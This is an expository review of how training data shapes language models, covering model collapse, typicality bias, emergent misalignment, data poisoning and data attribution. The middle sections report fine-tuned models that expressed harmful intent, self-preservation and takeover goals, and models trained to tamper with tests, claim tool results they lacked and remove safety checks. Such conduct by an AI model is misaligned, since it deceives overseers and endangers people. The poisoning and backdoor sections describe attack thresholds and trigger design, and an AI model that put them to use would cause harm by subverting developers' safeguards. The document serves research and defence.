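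Researchers disagree about how much generated data is safe, partly because they use "model collapse" for anything from a modest increase in error to meaningless output. In an August 2026 review, Xie and Hu write that even a small share of generated data can cause collapse, but also that mixed training is stable if the share stays below a limit that depends on the task. They recommend 30% to 50% generated data for models that follow instructions and at most 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning, but cite no evidence for these figures.

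### One round with a filter

Post-training on a teacher's answers is usually closer to one generation of this process than to a hundred. It also uses far more than 100 examples, and the student has already learned from extensive human text. Refitting a Gaussian once to 10,000 samples loses only 0.01% of its variance, so sampling error alone is a minor concern.

Filtering can reduce variety much more than training on unfiltered samples does. If a developer discards every sample more than one standard deviation from the mean, as a quality filter might discard unusual answers, this removes 32% of the samples but 71% of the variance. That is more in one round than the expected loss over 100 unfiltered generations. Filters that check answers against known results are less harmful because they add information from outside the teacher and can keep different correct explanations.

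The student also starts from the teacher's range of outputs, which may already be narrow. Rounds of distillation can form a chain, since the teacher may have learned from an older model's answers. Annotators who submit AI text as their own work make this harder to control, because they lower the share of human data without the developer's knowledge.

### One source or several

Using several teachers might preserve more variety. Schaffelder and Gatt tested this with Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 questions with human answers. They replaced the human answers with answers from either a single Llama model or four models that each answered a quarter of the questions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each new version of the dataset and on the original.

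The generated answers were about three times as long as the human ones (243 tokens versus 79), but their vocabulary grew more slowly. Based on curves fitted to vocabulary size, a million tokens of human answers would contain about 64,000 different words, compared with 43,000 for the smallest Llama. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Fine-tuned on | Perplexity of its answers | Perplexity on human answers | Word variety within an answer (0–100) | Self-preference |
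|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.30 | 8.33 | 75.1 | 0.258 |
| Its own answers | 1.26 | 11.04 | 73.1 | 0.193 |
| Four small models' answers | 1.38 | 6.88 | 75.5 | 0.159 |
| Human answers | 2.68 | 4.34 | 76.6 | −0.013 |

The first column measures how well the original Llama model predicts the tuned model's answers, and the second measures how well the tuned model predicts human text. In both, lower figures mean better prediction. Training on its own answers made the model more predictable and worse at predicting human text, while the mixture did better on both measures and human data did best. The choice of training data seems to affect phrasing more than ideas, because variety of meaning did not differ significantly between the tuned models.

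The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources. The single source was always a Llama model, and in some tests it was the student itself, while most of the mixed data came from other families. Text from one unrelated teacher might have helped as much. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of source variety from the effects of other differences that mixing introduces.

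Training on human answers had a serious drawback, which was that it made the models respond more harmfully to plainly harmful requests. On a five-point scale, harmfulness rose by 1.93 points in the smaller model and 0.90 in the larger one, compared with average rises of 0.06 and 0.01 after training on generated answers. The researchers suggest that human data may have overwritten the models' safety training because it changed their outputs more. Some of the harmful answers were poorly written, which would make them less useful to an attacker.

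On jailbreak prompts, the effect of training on answers from several models depended on the size of those models. Students trained on answers from several small models were safer than students trained on answers from one, but with medium or large models, mixing sources made students less safe. An LLM judge from the Llama family did all the scoring, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. Still, a developer can't assume that a more varied dataset is safer.

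The last column of the table shows how strongly the model prefers its own summaries when acting as a judge, where zero means no self-preference. Training on human data reduced this from 0.238 to 0.060 in the larger model. A general preference for AI-written summaries over human ones was harder to remove. The same training eliminated it in the smaller judge but only reduced it from 0.620 to 0.498 in the larger one.

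### A preference for familiar text

Human ratings can narrow a model's outputs even when people wrote all the example answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of mode collapse to typicality bias, a preference for familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easily read statements as truer. The researchers add this preference to the reward:

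$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is the probability that a pretrained model gives the answer, and α is the strength of the bias.

The estimates of α come from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with the pretrained model GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42% to 47% higher odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating. The effect remained across all 28,283 pairs after adjusting for correctness.

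This is good evidence that annotators rate typical text higher, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance, and the clearer one may also be more typical. In a second test, pretrained models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs across four datasets, but GPT-4 had labelled one of those datasets, so not all of that agreement reflects human preferences.

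With the drift penalty β used in reinforcement learning, the ideal tuned model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If several answers are equally useful, the exponential term is the same for all of them, so only γ changes their shares. Suppose three comparisons for air pressure are equally useful, and the model at first uses a lid 50% of the time, a blanket 30% and a crowd 20%. With γ = 2 the shares become 66%, 24% and 11%. With γ = 5 they become 92%, 7% and 1%.

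The measured α can't go directly into this formula because it was estimated from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The odds are safer to use. Odds 42% higher correspond to a reward gap of 0.35, so ideal training multiplies the odds of the more typical answer by 1.4 if β is 1 and by 33 if β is 0.1.

Collecting more ratings won't remove typicality bias, just as it won't remove the preference for length. Post-training doesn't always reduce variety, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs vary more than the data they are meant to match, and that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low. Overfitting during SFT and rigid chat formats can also reduce variety. Showing how much typicality bias contributes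 to the loss would require training otherwise identical models with and without it.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes only the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. They reasoned that the most typical reply to such a request is a varied set. They compared this prompt with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. The table gives the average variety of meaning out of 100.

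| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain in variety came from asking for a list, especially for jokes. Human raters also saw little difference between plain lists and lists with probabilities for jokes (2.93 and 3.01 on a four-point scale), but for stories they saw almost no gain unless the prompt asked for probabilities. Longer requests somewhat lowered the quality of the answers, particularly in smaller models.

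A teacher's lack of variety can make a student less capable as well as more repetitive. *Verbalized Sampling* describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 mathematics problems, another model solved them, and students trained on the solutions. One student, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 40.7% before training and 34.5% after training on problems requested one at a time. When GPT-4.1 was asked for lists instead, the problems were more varied and the student scored 42.1%, or 45.5% if the lists included probabilities.

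*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports weaker results for the method. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, coverage was 92.8% if the prompt asked only for all the answers and 87.2% if it also asked for probabilities. With the instruction in the system prompt, coverage was 76.3% without probabilities and 77.6% with them, so the instruction's position mattered more than whether it asked for probabilities. Asking for several answers at once seems to be the reliable part of the method.

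*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that change what training rewards, which prompting cannot do. They include keeping rare but good answers in the preference data, training on many valid answers to the same prompt, and rewarding novelty as well as usefulness.

### Similar answers from different models

Switching to another developer's model may not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests that have many reasonable answers. They found that individual models repeated themselves and different models gave very similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly called it a river or a weaver, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared phrases in product descriptions, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our".

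Training on another model's outputs could produce such matches, but there are other possible causes. Time as a river is an old metaphor and the iPhone phrase sounds like ordinary advertising, so models could have learned both from human writing. Vu and colleagues note that GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi were all trained partly on Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Developers also use some of the same data firms, and annotators who all prefer familiar text will push separate models toward similar outputs.

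In the earlier example, two models that both use the lid, blanket and crowd comparisons 50%, 30% and 20% of the time will use the same one in 38% of cases. If preference training sharpens each model separately with γ = 5, they will agree in 85% of cases, even though neither was trained on the other's output. Similarity is therefore poor evidence of copying unless the models share something that common sources are unlikely to explain, such as an odd invented fact.

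Vu and colleagues found that language models trained on each other's outputs can gain useful knowledge from another developer's private data, but can also become more alike on shared tasks.

Automated judges may not detect a loss of variety. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each example and found that reward models and LLM judges matched human ratings less well on answers that people disagreed about, even when overall quality was comparable. If developers use such judges to select training data, they could discard answers that a sizeable minority prefers.

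### When less variety does no harm

Variety has no value in itself when a question has one right answer. If a pretrained model gives the boiling point of water on Everest as 70 °C in 60% of its answers and wrong figures in the rest, tuning it to give 70 °C every time is an improvement. Consistency is also better when an output must follow a required file format or include a safety warning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that too much variety produces random, unhelpful answers.

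Even when a request is open-ended, a person who wants an explanation for a child loses little if everyone else gets the same explanation. The lack of variety becomes apparent across many users. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment in which AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Teachers with 30 essays to mark, or researchers who use a model to simulate survey answers, would quickly notice the similarity.

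Narrowing also matters when a developer needs many different attempts at a hard problem. If an unusual method solves the problem and the model tries it 5% of the time, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will use it. If tuning reduces the rate to 0.5%, that chance falls to 8%, and reinforcement learning will rarely have a success to reward. A benchmark that scores only the model's first answer could still show an improvement.

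## Small amounts of bad data with broad effects

The percentage of bad answers in a dataset is a poor guide to the damage they do. If 250 of 100,000 example answers contain scattered mistakes, they may do little harm, but if all 250 teach the same thing, the model may learn it even though the other 99.75% of the answers are good. In some experiments, what a model learned this way also affected its behavior far beyond the subject of the examples.

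### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Its answers expressed a willingness to harm people, a desire to preserve itself and goals such as taking over the world, although nothing of the kind appeared in the training data. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that results from training on a narrow task.

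*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the misalignment rate depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so the flaws in the code mattered, not just the training on code.

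Betley and colleagues also tested the role of intent with a control in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) builds on this control. Inoculation prompting, a remedy for emergent misalignment, also requests the bad behaviour in the training examples. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a test on GPT-4.1-mini in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from about 20% to 3%, although targeted prompts could bring much of it back.

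*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the loss of refusals as a separate fault from emergent misalignment. An emergently misaligned model goes beyond failing to refuse and offers harmful ideas in reply to ordinary questions. Harmless distillation data can also cause a loss of refusals, and very little data can be enough. In *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024) cite a 2023 experiment in which training on ten examples weakened a model's safeguards, even when the examples were harmless.

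### Wrong advice in narrow fields

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that bad advice has the same effect as bad code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each field, it also wrote a set of correct answers, a set of obviously wrong ones and a set of subtly wrong ones. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and tested each copy on 44 questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

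Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the correct sets did not. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, one model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers, which reviewers are more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd replies, which the grader classed as incoherent instead of misaligned.

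GPT-4o wrote the wrong answers under an instruction to be wrong, and the student might have absorbed that instruction through the text, much as students pick up hidden traits from a teacher. To test this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on another model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model wrote its own answers and received only a score for each, but it still became misaligned. In their written reasoning, models trained this way sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

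### Characters learned in pretraining

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. Of the 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

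One explanation for these broad effects is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including villains. A reckless character is more likely to give reckless medical advice, so strengthening the model's tendency to imitate that character lowers the training loss on every example of such advice. But this also makes the model more likely to express the character's views on money, power and other people.

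A rough calculation shows why the share of bad examples needed could then vary so much. Suppose the model weighs a reckless character against a careful one. A bad answer is r_b times as probable from the reckless character, and a good answer is r_g times as probable from the careful one. After n_b bad and n_g good answers, the log-odds of the reckless character have changed by

$$n_b \log r_b - n_g \log r_g$$

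Suppose a bad answer is 10 times as likely to come from a reckless character as from a careful one (r_b = 10), and a good answer is 1.1 times as likely to come from the careful one (r_g = 1.1). The data then favours the reckless character when more than 4% of the answers are bad. If r_b is only 1.3, perhaps because ordinary careless programmers also write insecure code, the threshold rises to 27%. If both characters are equally likely to make the mistake, r_b is 1 and even a large number of mistakes won't favour the reckless one. These numbers are invented, and fine-tuning doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but it explains why an error that suggests bad intent could matter more than an ordinary one.

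The measured thresholds differ between fields. Wang and colleagues varied the share of wrong examples in a dataset of 6,000. Subtly wrong health advice caused misalignment at 25% of the data, and insecure code at 75%. The toxic persona feature became more active at only 5%, or 300 examples, when the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The thresholds are approximate because the researchers tried only a few mixtures. The dataset size was fixed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the share of bad examples from the effect of their number.

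Newer work mostly supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and raised misalignment to as much as 62% by strengthening single features in aligned models. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would produce misaligned answers. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three of the five most important attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) were the same in every misaligned model tested.

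Researchers still do not agree on why misalignment spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the proposed explanations depend too much on particular datasets and on features that researchers define subjectively. It examines whether the spread would be surprising given how similar the training examples and test questions are according to the base model.

### How quickly good data reverses it

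Wang and colleagues took the model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, bringing the score to 0.5%. The paper gives the number of examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another, both far fewer than the 6,000 that caused the misalignment. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

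This speed is hard to explain with the picture of two characters, in which 140 good answers could hardly outweigh 6,000 bad ones. It may also be partly an artifact of response length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned models. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in response length. A small batch of good data may therefore change how a model writes before it changes much else, so developers shouldn't rely on it to repair the model.

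### Which models are affected

Schreiber and Goldstein made the broadest attempt at replication, with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code finished it with "end the friendship", and the copy trained on insecure code finished it with a threat to track the person down with a gun. They counted a model as misaligned only if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the other. They then repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice.

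| | Insecure code | Reckless medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Open models affected | 2 of 12 consistently | 12 of 12 |
| Task learned before misalignment appeared (average) | 93% | 38.6% |
| Correlation between model size and misalignment | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Early stopping avoided it and kept 90% of task learning | 5 of 7 runs | Never |

The result for code supports the paper's title, since most affected models learned the task first and became misaligned only with further training. GPT-4o also became misaligned. Its fine-tuning service does not let customers stop training partway, but a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the effect. The medical result is less reassuring because early stopping could not separate the skill from the misalignment, although some of the test questions concerned harm and safety and so overlapped with the training material.

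The two open models that insecure code consistently misaligned both had more than 200 billion parameters. But medical advice affected the smaller models too, and Wang and colleagues cite a study in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, so this size is not a general threshold. Rates are difficult to compare between studies because they use different questions, judges and definitions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore measures the change in eight separate behaviours and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. A score taken only after fine-tuning would include faults the model already had.

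### Careless annotators and faulty teachers

The wrong-advice datasets were artificial. A capable model wrote thousands of deliberate errors in a consistent voice, whereas careless annotators get some answers right, make varied errors, and show little sign of malice in their writing.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on naturally bad human data, including 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions and 6,000 vulnerable functions from public code. Misalignment was below 1% once they excluded models that had become incoherent. The toxic persona feature was barely active, and the bad datasets did only slightly more harm than good human datasets, and not consistently. The incoherent models gave some nasty answers, but so did models trained on good human code. The cause was probably a mismatch between the human writing and the model's own, since the problem shrank when GPT-4o lightly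 reworded the data.

This is the best available evidence on careless annotators, and it suggests that ordinary mistakes are unlikely to make a model malicious. But Wang and colleagues say that more clearly malicious human data might still cause emergent misalignment, as might human data given to a model that has had no reinforcement learning.

The risk from a faulty teacher can only be inferred. Data from a teacher that answers many health questions wrongly in the same confident tone resembles the subtly wrong datasets more than data from a crowd of tired annotators does. But most teachers err from ignorance, and none of these experiments compared a teacher's honest errors with deliberate ones. If apparent intent matters, as the inoculation result suggests, honest errors should do less harm. Students trained on wrong reasoning traces mostly kept their ability, which also suggests less harm.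 A reward model that consistently prefers wrong answers could be more dangerous, since rewarding wrong answers made o3-mini misaligned. But the grader in that experiment was built to reward errors, while human raters prefer them only some of the time.

Training on examples of cheating has subtler effects. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that passed their tests by tampering with the tests or hardcoding the results. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it became more likely to claim to have results from tools it did not have and to remove safety checks. The training examples were synthetic, but a contractor who writes code only to pass a weak check could produce similar ones.

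### When clean data strengthens bad data

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which adding good data strengthened the effect of bad data, although developers often assume that good data dilutes it. The prompts in each set of bad examples shared a marker, such as a user's name. In one experiment, the bad examples were 600 requests for a bird's name, answered with names that went out of use long ago. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these alone gave 19th-century-style answers 8.1% of the time when the marker was present. Adding 20,000 similar requests with modern bird names and no marker raised the rate to 71.9%. The rate stayed low for prompts without the marker.

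A larger share of bad examples also did not always have a larger effect when the size of the dataset was fixed. In another experiment, a teacher told to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for the marked prompts. With 30,000 lists in total, students never answered in German when the lists were all clean or all bad. The rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were bad.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a method that fits weights to data while penalising large ones. In a simplified version, let a be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task and b the part that it attributes to the marker. With P bad examples and C clean ones, training minimises

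$$P(1-a-b)^2 + C a^2 + \lambda_a a^2 + \lambda_b b^2$$

The task and marker always occur together in the bad examples, so how the credit for the trait is split between them depends only on the penalties λ. If λ_b is larger, most of the credit goes to the task, and the trait barely appears when the marker occurs in an unrelated question. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which pushes the task's weight a towards zero, so the marker's weight b has to rise to fit the bad examples. With λ_a = 10, λ_b = 90 and 1,000 bad examples, b is 0.10 without clean data, 0.52 with 100 clean examples and 0.85 with 1,000. With only ten bad examples, b is still only about 0.10 even with 10,000 clean ones. The experiments also needed a minimum number of bad examples for the effect to appear.

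Mixing clean data with bad data can undermine safety measures. Clarke and colleagues mixed examples of cheating, each with an inoculation prompt, with ordinary answers to similar tasks. When cheating examples made up 20% of the mixture, the Qwen model's misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 15.7%, compared with 6.7% when it was trained on the cheating examples alone. Misalignment under an ordinary prompt did not rise. A developer who tests a suspect batch by training on it alone could therefore see no effect and approve it, then find that the full mixture produces a misaligned model. The prompt feature that triggers the misalignment might also be accidental, such as a template that one data firm uses for all its prompts, though the experiments did not test that. Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect, so the danger comes mainly from clean data that closely resembles the bad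 examples.

### Tampering with ratings

The faults described so far could all arise by accident, but someone could also plant a backdoor on purpose. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who wanted a trigger that would switch off a model's refusals. They altered part of Anthropic's public preference data and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the result.

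Altering 0.5% of the comparisons (212) lowered the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a standard test would have missed the change. But the backdoor reliably reached the final chat model only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were altered.

Reinforcement learning gives some protection because the annotator can't write or score the model's answers at that stage. The model must first produce a harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger, and the reward model must then score it highly enough to change the model's behaviour. However, the experiment assumed that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in reinforcement learning, and the attack needed fewer bad comparisons when training made more passes over the data. The experiment also kept the dataset's size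 fixed, so it doesn't show whether a developer with ten times as many comparisons would be safe from 2,100 bad ones.

More recent models can also learn a preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes direct preference optimisation (DPO) on data in which 10% of the pairs were bad. Two models learned to prefer the planted answer in nearly all of those pairs, but this carried over only partly to the answers they wrote to new prompts. DPO can widen the gap between two answers without making the preferred one likely. Both models also improved on a test of helpfulness, one of them by 18.3 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at that test would have seen no sign of the bad data.

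### A nearly constant number of documents

The clearest evidence that the number of bad documents can matter more than their share of the data comes from pretraining. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models got far more clean text. The backdoor was fairly harmless and made the model write gibberish after a trigger. The table shows the small share of each model's training data that came from 250 bad documents, or about 420,000 tokens.

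| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 bad documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor worked about equally well in all four model sizes, even though the poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20. A plausible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text. The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents.

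Souly and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and the number of bad examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. The tuned models still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well on standard benchmarks as models without the backdoor.

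The number is unlikely to be constant in every setting. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to bad pretraining data depends on both its size and how far training has progressed. Souly and colleagues studied only simple backdoors, and in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports somewhat reassuring results for a different kind of tampering, in which planted web comments make a model favour one name over another. After SFT, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of that effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Post-training may be less effective at removing a hidden backdoor,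 since ordinary examples never contain the trigger.

### Who can alter the data

If a poisoning attack needs a fixed number of bad examples rather than a fixed share of the data, a larger dataset gives no protection, and every extra contributor adds risk. Suppose 500 contractors each write 200 of the 100,000 examples in a dataset. An attack that needed 5% of the data would take 25 contractors working together. One contractor supplies just 0.2% of the data, but Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a smaller model that needed only 100 examples.

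Hiring through contracting firms gives more people access to the training data, because the developer seldom chooses or even knows the individual workers. Souly and colleagues note that hostile people could join such firms, though researchers have studied how practical this is less than they have studied tampering with public web pages. Third-party datasets extend access to the people who wrote, collected, filtered and hosted the records. A firm that supplies several laboratories could also pass the same bad examples to all of them. Checking for malicious content is not enough, because examples like the wrong car maintenance advice that Wang and colleagues studied would look like ordinary poor work.

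Developers can limit some of the access annotators have to the data. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr altered, the same annotator wrote each prompt and rated the answers to it. Rando and Tramèr suggest giving the two jobs to different people, which would make it harder for one dishonest worker to control both the trigger and the label.

The two main studies of tampering show that it is technically possible, but neither documents a real attack on post-training data. Rando and Tramèr simulated their annotator, and Souly and colleagues altered data for their own experiments, so the studies don't show how often anyone has tried to tamper with a commercial model. The contractor who claimed to pick the worst answers deliberately is closer to a real case, but that account is unverified and describes sabotage without a hidden trigger.

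## Tracing a behaviour back to its data

In the experiments on poisoned and misleading data, the researchers knew which examples were bad because they had put them there. A developer who notices an unwanted behaviour in a finished model has to work backwards from the behaviour to the data. The developer wants to know how the model would behave if some of its data had been different, and the only direct way to find out is to retrain it. Methods that need less compute mainly help the developer choose which data to change in a retraining run.

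### Searching the data and comparing stages

The easiest method is to search the training data for the behaviour, which works well when the behaviour involves particular words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated its models' growing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Later counts showed that "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

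OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without these words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the answers with creatures. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without it. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for GPT-5.5 also contained many goblins, which suggests that rewarded answers had become examples for later training. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data. Its explanation is persuasive, but it did not report retraining a model with only one of these changes, so we don't know how much each source contributed.

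A search can miss flattery that uses no stock phrases, just as decontamination can miss a paraphrased test question. The search also finds nothing when a model picks up a trait from training on lists of numbers. Finding examples of a behaviour doesn't prove that they caused it.

If the developer has saved a checkpoint after each training stage, measuring the behaviour in each checkpoint shows which stage introduced it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* with OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose training data are public. After SFT, the model almost never complied with harmful requests. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), it complied 7.6% of the time when the request also contained a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Safety tests seldom add such instructions, so they would probably miss this behaviour.

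As in the owl experiment, the best comparison is a model fine-tuned on matched clean data, because fine-tuning can change behaviour even when the data is clean. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on data with no intended preference made models more likely to name some animals and less likely to name others.

### Comparing activations

The DPO stage of OLMo 2 used 378,341 preference pairs, too many for a person to read. Activation methods rank them automatically by estimating how each would shift the model's internal state. These methods start with a direction that represents the trait, which researchers compute much like the steering vectors in the work on subliminal learning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes how to choose the layer by steering the model at several layers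 and finding where the output changes most while the text stays coherent.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues used such directions in *Persona Vectors* (2025) for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Their projection difference scores a training example by comparing its answer y with the answer y′ that the model itself gives to the same prompt x:

$$s(x,y) = v^\top\left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right]$$

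Here v is the trait direction and a is the activation. Suppose a flattering training answer measures 2.1 along the flattery direction. If the model's own answer measures 0.6, the score is 1.5, and training on the example should make the model more flattering. If its own answer already measures 2.0, the score is only 0.1. Averaging the scores across a dataset forecasts its effect before any training. According to Xiao and Aranguri, *Persona Vectors* found strong correlations between how training data measured along these directions and how behaviour changed after fine-tuning.

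*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method by filtering datasets and retraining. The method did well when the training data were close in subject to the behaviour, but was less reliable when they were not, for example when mistakes in school mathematics led to malicious answers. It took 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for a standard gradient method. A simpler version, which leaves out the model's own answer, took 57 seconds. On a set of real human-written conversations, training on the 5% that this version ranked safest improved conversational ability as much as training on the full set, with a much smaller rise in malicious answers.

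For preference data, Xiao and Aranguri compared the activations for the chosen and rejected answers. They removed the highest-ranked pairs, retrained the model from its SFT checkpoint and measured harmful compliance again. The table compares their activation method with random removal, a gradient method and an LLM judge that rated how toxic the answers were.

| Pairs removed | Random (%) | Activations (%) | Gradients (%) | LLM judge (%) |
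|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 12,000 | 8.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 30,000 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 3.6 |

The activation method was the worst of the three at the smallest size and the best at the largest. It was also the cheapest, at an estimated $30 to rank the whole dataset, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge. Many of the top-ranked pairs had the wrong label, with the harmful answer preferred to the refusal. Swapping the labels of 30,000 top-ranked pairs reduced compliance to 1.7%, but swapping 30,000 random pairs also reduced it, to 5.0%, so the ranking explains only part of the reduction.

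Comparisons of activation shifts also have to account for changes that fine-tuning causes whatever the dataset. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) examined 24 versions of a Qwen model, each fine-tuned for a different trait. About half of each version's activation shift was common to all 24, so two datasets can look related only because both were used for fine-tuning.

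### Estimating influence with gradients

Gradient methods estimate how a trained model would change if one example had counted slightly more in training. Let f measure the behaviour, for instance as the log-probability of a flattering answer. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the influence of example z as

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

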